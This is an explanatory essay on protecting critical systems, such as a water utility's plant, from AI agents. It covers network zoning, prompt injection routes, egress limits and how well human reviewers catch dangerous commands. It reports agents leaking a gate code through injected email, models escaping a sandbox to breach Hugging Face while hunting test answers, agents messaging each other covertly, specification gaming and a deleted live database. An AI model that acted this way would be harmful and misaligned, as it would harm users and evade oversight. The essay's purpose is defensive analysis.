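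Most calls carry two identities, the assistant's own and that of the person it is working for. Under the December guidance, logs should distinguish an AI system from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell the assistant's orders from a clerk's. But if the assistant used only its own identity, it would have the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because the ticketing system couldn't determine whether a manager or a customer was behind the request. With the person's identity as well, the policy point can give the assistant that person's rights.

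The assistant has no plant account. An engineer who agrees with one of its work orders logs in to the plant and makes the change by hand. This takes a few minutes per order, and it only helps if the engineer checks the order first.

### Where the two approaches disagree

Zoning and zero trust often give the same answer, but not always.

| Request | Zones alone | Zero trust alone |
|---|---|---|
| A program on the office network reads billing records it doesn't need | Allow, if billing is in the same zone | Refuse |
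| An engineer at home, with a checked laptop and a second login factor, reads live pump data | Refuse, or require the jump host | Allow |
| A pump controller with built-in AI contacts its maker's cloud service | Refuse | Allow, if both ends prove who they are and the policy permits it |
| An operator in the control room stops a pump while the identity service is down | Allow | Refuse |

Zero trust is better suited to the first request, because being in the same building doesn't justify access to customers' bank details, but zones are better suited to the last. CISA and its partners call emergency access non-negotiable. They recommend documented procedures and, where necessary, closely audited, time-limited emergency accounts.

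The other two requests depend on how far the company trusts its policy point. If it relies on zero trust alone, one mistake in the policy could expose a pump to the whole internet. If a request has to pass both the zone boundary and the policy check, both have to fail. Suppose that each wrongly lets through 1% of harmful requests and that their mistakes are independent. The share that gets through both is

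$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The same administrator may manage the firewall and the policy, so a single stolen password could open both. Both checks may also pass a request from a hijacked agent that has permission to cross. But the calculation supports keeping the boundary around the plant even after the company has bought a good policy system, particularly when the equipment behind the boundary can't check requests itself.

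### What older plant equipment can't do

Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, and most plant networks have no authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network may accept a command from any machine that can reach it. It can't check a token or query a decision point to find out whether the sender is allowed to open a valve. The company has to put the check in front of the controller, for example by requiring a second login factor at the jump host. Anything that gets past that check is still fully trusted.

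Even ordinary security work can cause harm. A routine network scan may knock an old device offline. Installing a patch may mean stopping the process, and monitoring software may need more resources than the device has or may void its warranty. Logs are often minimal, so an investigator might learn that a valve opened but not which program sent the command.

Encryption can also cause problems by adding delay or by stopping a process when a certificate expires. CISA and its partners generally consider digital signatures safer, because they can show who sent a message while leaving it readable. If a device supports neither, the company can route the device's traffic through a gateway that adds protection, but traffic between the gateway and the device remains unprotected.

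Predictable traffic is one advantage of older plants. The same controllers exchange much the same messages every day, so monitoring software can learn what is normal and flag anything else. An agent that queried the controllers in a different order each time would make the traffic much harder to monitor. This is another reason to give the assistant a copy of the readings instead of a connection to the pumps.

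The water company can buy controllers with logins, logs and secure protocols as the old ones wear out. It should check that someone switches these features on, because plants often leave them disabled so that new devices will work with old ones.

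## Whether zones contain an agent that is allowed to cross them

Suppose the water company lets its assistant answer routine emails and relies on zones alone, so the ticketing system returns results for any search the assistant makes. A customer's email about low pressure also contains a hidden request for the gate code of the nearest pumping station. The assistant searches the tickets, finds the code in a repair crew's notes and includes it in the reply.

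The company approved every connection in this attack. The mail server may send text to the assistant, and the assistant may search tickets and send replies. A firewall can check which machines are communicating and sometimes what kind of request they are making, but it can't detect that a stranger prompted the search. The company's communication matrix has no entry that lets customers read tickets, but the assistant now gives them an unlisted way to do so.

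An agent that is allowed to cross zones can undo much of the work that went into the matrix. With five classes of network, allowing traffic only between neighbours cuts the possible flows from 20 to 8, but an agent that can read from and write to all five makes all 20 possible again.

Defenders of zoning can reply that the company designed its conduits badly and that tighter ones might have protected the gate code. The assistant still has no route to the pumps, so no email can make it change the chlorine dose.

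### How harm gets past a boundary

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Many agents run code in a container but use email or database tools outside it, which is why the container on MATRA's booking platform didn't lower the risk of data theft. Shared services can cause the same problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which models had no direct internet access but could use an internal service to install software packages. That service could reach the internet, and the models exploited flaws in it to get out. In July 2026 they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No attacker had hijacked the models, which were looking for the answers to a test.

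Data can also leave through a service the company has approved, as it did through Microsoft Teams in EchoLeak. Such leaks are easy to miss. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in web pages that an agent previewed automatically, and the agent sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's answers missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the data left in a web request while the answer was a harmless summary. The model was small and is now old, so current assistants would probably leak less often. But a check that looks only at answers would miss this kind of leak from any model.

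### Reading in one service, writing in another

In the third route, the agent reads a hostile instruction in one service and carries it out in another. This needs neither a flaw in the sandbox nor an outside server. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) tested such attacks on imitations of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each scenario ran roughly as follows.

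1. A user makes an ordinary request that leaves a detail open. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update the notes on a customer's account and email a summary to the account's owner.
2. An attacking model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a hostile text, and the software puts it somewhere an outsider could write. Here, the account notes falsely state that summaries now go to a "compliance" address.
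3. The agent reads the notes and does the task. If the attack works, it emails the summary to the attacker.
4. A second copy of Haiku judges whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The attacker reads the judge's comments and can try up to five times.

The main set has 215 scenarios. Counting partial successes, attacks succeeded in 32% of them against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. A separate set of 50 scenarios covers only attacks that start in one service and do harm in another. Dingeto and Leeney ran it only on Haiku 4.5, and 68% of the attacks succeeded. With 50 scenarios, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

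These rates are too high to use as forecasts. Dingeto and Leeney selected the main scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those where an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked, so they treat the results as upper bounds. Newer models also resist injection much better in other tests. But whatever the exact rate, a firewall that allowed the agent's connections would have stopped none of the attacks, because in every scenario the agent had permission to use the services involved.

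Dingeto and Leeney, who work at StackOne Technologies, also tested their own classifier, which scans what services return before the agent reads it. In scenarios where attacks had worked before, it cut the success rate from 86–88% to about 11% on three models. But they reused the same hostile texts, and an attacker who adapted them to the classifier might succeed much more often, as happened with the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested.

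### Two findings from the UK AI Security Institute

An agent might also attack a boundary directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has two relevant results.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the developers' misuse filters. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

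Because egress was open, the agents could reach people who had nothing to do with the test without escaping from anything. No hostile email or web page prompted them, so a firm can't prevent this kind of harm by screening what its agents read. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of them. AISI can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, but in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

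In the second result, from December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over part of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no active defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The network had separately managed sections for office work, administration and research, and the models had to take control of the research section. Dividing a network is therefore not enough to stop a capable attacker that nobody is monitoring. But the setup error let the models reach internal services that the outer boundary should have blocked, so the result is weaker evidence about firewalls than about the defences behind them. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security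 team time to notice. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade such a team.

An assistant that can only search tickets and file orders would have little chance of mounting an attack like this, but an agent that can run its own code inside a company's network starts much closer to where the models in the test did.

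### Denying outbound traffic by default

The usual remedy for unrestricted outbound traffic is to block everything a task doesn't need. The reference design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) lets an agent reach only the network's name-lookup service, a gateway to its tools and a short list of outside addresses, typically just the model supplier's. The sandbox where the agent runs code usually has no outside access.

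A list of approved sites is too coarse if an attacker can have an account on one of them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that checks the site, path and type of every request and refuses anything that no rule allows. It can allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads to it. The rules can also change during a task. Setup can run with wider access, and the proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules before the agent runs its first command.

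Lan and colleagues found lists of permitted domains considerably more effective than defences in the prompt. There is little other research on this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only one paper on egress control.

Denying traffic by default stops an agent from sending data to a stranger's server. A rule that allowed only downloads would probably also have stopped the agents in AISI's July test from contacting the open-source project. But denying traffic by default doesn't fix flaws in the permitted services, which OpenAI's models used to get out, or stop the assistant from emailing a gate code to a customer it is allowed to answer. It also doesn't limit what an agent can learn. In April 2026 AISI gave an agent outside access only to language model services, and the agent still worked out the organisation's name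 and the full name of the person running it.

Restrictions like these also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under a strict policy that limited network access to listed destinations, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The share of tasks completed fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, the cost per task rose by 16–167%, and seven tasks became impossible. The paper didn't test the network rule separately, but it did test removing only the administrator rights. The table gives the results for the agents whose costs rose least and most.

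| Agent | No restrictions | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks completed | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cost of all 89 tasks | $13 | $14 | $15 |
| Grok 4.5, tasks completed | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5, cost of all 89 tasks | $46 | $82 | $123 |

Removing administrator rights caused most or all of the drop in success for both agents. The network and file rules together changed the success rate by less than three points, which could be chance with three attempts per task, but they raised Grok's bill by half. Blocking most outbound traffic may therefore prevent fewer tasks from being completed than the overall figures suggest.

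### One agent per zone, with fixed messages between them

The water company could use one agent for customer email and another for ticketing. Hidden text in an email could then directly hijack only the mail agent, which can't search tickets. But the two agents would still need to communicate, unless staff copied everything across. If the mail agent sends an ordinary written summary, that summary can include the hostile instruction. This is how Peters-Gill and colleagues' notification agent ended up emailing job applicants' details to an outsider.

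Defenders therefore want agents to exchange only fixed-format messages, which ordinary code can check. Suppose that the mail agent can report one of 5 kinds of fault, in one of 40 districts, at one of 3 levels of urgency. The number of possible messages is

$$5 \times 40 \times 3 = 600$$

None of the 600 is an instruction to look up a gate code. The one egress paper in the July survey tested a similar design, along with limits on how much detail agents give out. In hundreds of simulations, the two measures together substantially reduced successful attacks, and the agents still did their tasks.

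An attacker can still choose which of the 600 messages to trigger, and a false report of a burst main could send a crew across the city at night. Each added free-text field also weakens the format. Repair crews will soon ask for a description of the fault, and an attacker could put an instruction in it. An address is less of a problem, because code can copy it from the customer's account.

The ticketing agent's answers also need a fixed format. Suppose it can reply only with one of five statuses, such as "crew on its way". Five replies can distinguish at most $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possibilities, so even someone who had hijacked both agents would need at least six replies to extract a four-digit code. A daily limit on replies would slow them down further.

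Separate agents must also be unable to exchange text unchecked. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but they used the package service to leave one another messages and then divided up the work. The water company's ticketing system could become a similar channel. If the mail agent copies hostile text from a customer into a ticket and the ticketing agent later reads it, the text has crossed the boundary even though neither agent sent the other a message.

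### Short-lived credentials and checks at the source

A system can issue a credential for a single task and have it expire a few minutes later, which makes stolen and forgotten credentials much less useful. The token used to delete PocketOS's database had been sitting in a file, and OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the internet. Credentials that lasted ten minutes would very likely have expired before they were found. But short lifetimes do little against an agent that someone hijacks during a task, because the agent's credential is still valid and it needs only a few seconds to misuse it.

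Checking permissions at the data source would have protected the gate code. If the assistant had searched with only the customer's rights, it would have found that customer's own fault reports and nothing from the repair crews. Because the ticketing system enforces it, the check works however the hostile text reached the assistant.

An assistant is harder to contain when it works for someone with wide access. If an engineer asks it to follow up on the day's emails, it has the engineer's rights, and an attacker can use those rights by sending a hostile email. In AgentRedBench's customer-account scenario, the user is likewise allowed to read the account and send email, and the attacker changes only the recipient.

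A check on the recipient could stop that. Dingeto and Leeney suggest taking the reply address from the original message's sender, never from its text. Information-flow control is a more general version of this check. Users can also help by stating limits. When a request included a limit, such as updating only a ticket's description, attacks that tried to exceed it succeeded at most 2% of the time. But the limit works only if the model follows it, so a firm shouldn't treat it as a boundary.

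### What zoning achieves, and an experiment on the rest

Zoning limits the worst a hijacked agent can do, provided the boundary holds. The water company's assistant might leak tickets or send crews to the wrong street, but it can't change the pumps' settings. A data diode should keep this true even against a very capable attacker. The December result gives reason to trust an ordinary firewall less when the agent behind it can run its own code. Zoning alone provides little protection among the systems an agent is allowed to use. Most of the protection there has to come from fixed formats and from permission checks at the systems that receive the agent's requests.

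An experiment could test how much each of those measures adds. The organisers would build a realistic company network and give an agent tasks that cross its zones. They would start with a single agent behind a firewall, then add default-deny egress, separate agents, fixed formats, short-lived credentials and source checks one at a time, for six configurations in total. The attackers should include skilled people who know the defences and can rehearse. Detecting a fall in successful attacks from 20% to 10% takes about 200 scenarios per configuration, or 1,200 in all. The organisers should also count completed tasks, because a configuration could reduce successful attacks simply by preventing the agent from doing its work.

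Some runs should begin with the attacker already in control of the agent, to test whether the boundaries hold against a direct attack, and some should have a security team monitoring them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in its simulated network and test models that start outside it as well as inside. Those tests would help show whether models can break through a boundary, but they would not show what happens with an agent like the water company's unless some of the models also start with permission to cross.

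If attackers rarely caused serious harm in the strictest configuration and the agents still completed most of their tasks, firms could reasonably let agents work across zones. If attackers could still do serious damage using only valid messages and permitted requests, it would be safer to keep agents out of any zone where that damage would be unacceptable.

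## Whether language models should be connected to critical systems

The simplest way to prevent agents from causing unacceptable damage is never to connect them to a critical system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, comes close to recommending this. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering whether to drop a repetitive, low-value process instead of automating it.

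This is close to a ban, but a narrow connection, such as a read-only search of exported pump readings, could comply. The agencies also advise that a person approve high-impact actions, advice that would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work.

### The case for holding back

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and illustrate them with invented cases.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
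|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker approves payments through a purchasing agent |
| Design and configuration | The firm sets the system up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can exploit an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
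| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents | One agent invents an answer and the others accept it |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment wrongly, and scattered logs hide which one erred |

In the purchasing case, the firm gave the agent access to its finances, email and contracts to save time, and reviewed those permissions only when it deployed the agent. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output. By the time of the attack, the agent was much more important than it had been at that review.

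The agencies advise caution mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. Agents may act in ways their designers didn't foresee, and may behave differently during a test. Slight changes in wording can change the results, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies say these problems can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want firms to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A water company might lose some staff time by waiting a year, but connecting an agent too early could make people ill.

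An agent can cause harm without an attacker. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved and which it couldn't undo. The directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

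Booking a gym class carries very little risk, so a rule that limits agents to low-risk tasks would have allowed it. PocketOS's agent was also doing routine work when it deleted the live database. A firm therefore has to limit what an agent can change, as well as what people ask it to do.

### The case for connecting them

Operators can reply that AI is already in use in critical sectors. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses. The regulator's chairman said some of these uses may benefit customers overall, while an official called possible failures "a new risk category". WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general sought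 a similar review in October because the extent of utilities' AI use there isn't public.

These reports cover AI in general, including older predictive models, so they don't show how many utilities have connected a language model to anything critical. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% said their companies were still exploring it or at an early stage (Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*).

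Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes an example of what operators want: agents from the supplier Emerson that look for failing equipment in power and water plants, investigate the causes of faults and pick out the most critical alarms when hundreds go off at once. The agents recommend actions and leave the decision to staff. An operator can fairly argue that having a tired engineer read hundreds of alarms isn't safe either.

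Security teams have a more urgent argument, based on the speed of attacks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents, including against critical infrastructure. The techniques are familiar, but agents let attackers attack more organisations faster. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, says in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* that attackers use stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He argues that defenders can't respond with human-speed processes alone.

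The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. His main remedy is to give attackers less to reach, by requiring organisations to justify every plugin, long-lived credential and supplier connection. A new assistant would need the same justification. CISA recommends containment actions that the organisation has approved and tested in advance. An ordinary script could start some of those, and CISA doesn't tell defenders to deploy agents.

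A language model is more useful for deciding which alerts deserve a response. Even in its July 2026 statement about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It wants firms to start with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible.

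A simple calculation shows why those limits make sense. Suppose an agent can isolate a computer as soon as it suspects an attack. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack is real, $B$ the loss that isolation would prevent, and $C$ the cost of isolating the computer needlessly. Acting at once is worthwhile if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If wrongly isolating an office laptop costs £500 and stopping a real attack saves £50,000, the agent needs to be right only about 1% of the time. If needlessly cutting off a plant server costs as much as the attack would, the agent has to be right more than half the time. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make the agent shut systems down.

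Supporters also argue that if a firm refuses to provide an assistant, staff will use unapproved ones. This is plausible, but the nearest figures are for people who skip the checks in an approved tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. If people do this to save time, some would probably get round a ban as well. A utility can keep an unapproved tool off its plant network, but stopping a clerk from pasting a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a phone is much harder.

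### How well people catch bad requests

The usual compromise is for an agent to propose important actions and a person to approve them. The evidence on how well this works is discouraging.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment to see whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous one. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

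Fatigue only partly explains why people fail to block dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking people less often would help, but not nearly enough, because testers missed about five in six even early on.

Adding these reviewers to the classifier would hardly have helped either. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of them. Together they would have caught

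$$\frac{937 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer at a water company might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't work, but he wants more independent evidence and points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. He doesn't see how the classifier could catch this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

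People caught a larger share of bad requests in two other studies, possibly because bad requests were much more common there, though the tasks and participants also differed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group reviewed every action and blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven, and still approved 46% of those seven, so a good filter doesn't help much if the person approves what it flags. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about a flight.

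Yan also let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked the fewest of the seven, although its few "never" rules worked every time.

People reject more unsafe requests from agents when the approval prompt gives more context. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the prompt showed the user's original limit, the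 file's history and the combined effect, they approved 24%, but the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

The study had only 80 participants, and half of their requests were unsafe, which probably kept them alert. Most of the improvement came from providing more information, and the further benefit of organising it well could be due to chance. Letting the tracking software block actions itself cut the share of attacks that had an unsafe effect from 43% to 5% for one agent.

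Approval prompts often lack the information users need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

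The person could instead approve a whole plan once, a design surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read plans more carefully. But they may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than dangerous ones, and approving a plan doesn't help if hostile text later diverts the agent from it.

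### Expanding access in stages

The May guidance recommends deploying agents in phases, with regular evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. The water company could do this as follows.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the company checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Work on a model of the plant with no connection to the real one | It handles planted faults and hostile emails |
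| 2. Reading | Search tickets and exported readings | Its summaries match the engineers' own |
| 3. Advice | Draft orders that staff carry out | Staff notice deliberately bad drafts |
| 4. Reversible actions | File routine repair orders, up to a daily limit | Staff can cancel wrong orders in time |
| 5. High-impact actions | Propose turning off a street's water, with an engineer's approval each time | It stays at this stage |

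Power Magazine likewise advises utilities to start with a simulation, known as a digital twin. The company should decide in advance which events would move the assistant back a stage, such as a successful prompt injection, a new model version or a new tool, because managers will be tempted to explain an incident away after it happens.

Most supporters of connection would accept this order of stages. They disagree with the agencies about how much evidence each step requires, and the phrase "as assurance matures" doesn't specify an amount. The Australian Signals Directorate tells firms to test security tools in their own environment rather than rely on vendors' claims, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

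Evidence also accumulates most slowly for the actions that matter most. If the assistant files 300 routine orders a week without a serious mistake, after a year the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{300 \times 52} \approx 0.02\%$$

If the model proposes five water shut-offs a week, a year without errors shows only that its error rate is below about 1.2%. The company could lower that limit to 0.1% by running 3,000 simulated shut-offs without an error, but only if the simulation is realistic and the model doesn't behave better when it detects signs of a test. A model update could make either record out of date. Neither record gives much evidence of how the system would handle an attack, so the company also needs tests by skilled people who can rehearse their attacks and adapt them.

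The company can also measure how often its engineers catch bad shut-off requests. If it adds one deliberately bad request a week to the five real ones, and blocks it from taking effect, it will know after a year roughly what share they catch. The tests may also keep the engineers alert, since one request in six will be bad. If they catch 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. A catch rate of 95% would make the agencies' objection to this use much weaker.

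Defenders could collect similar evidence by having an agent record which computers it would have isolated while staff make the real decisions. If its choices are right often enough to pass the break-even point for laptops but not for plant servers, the company can let it isolate laptops. For an action that could poison people, no feasible number of trials would provide enough evidence, and the company would need a physical limit that the agent can't change.
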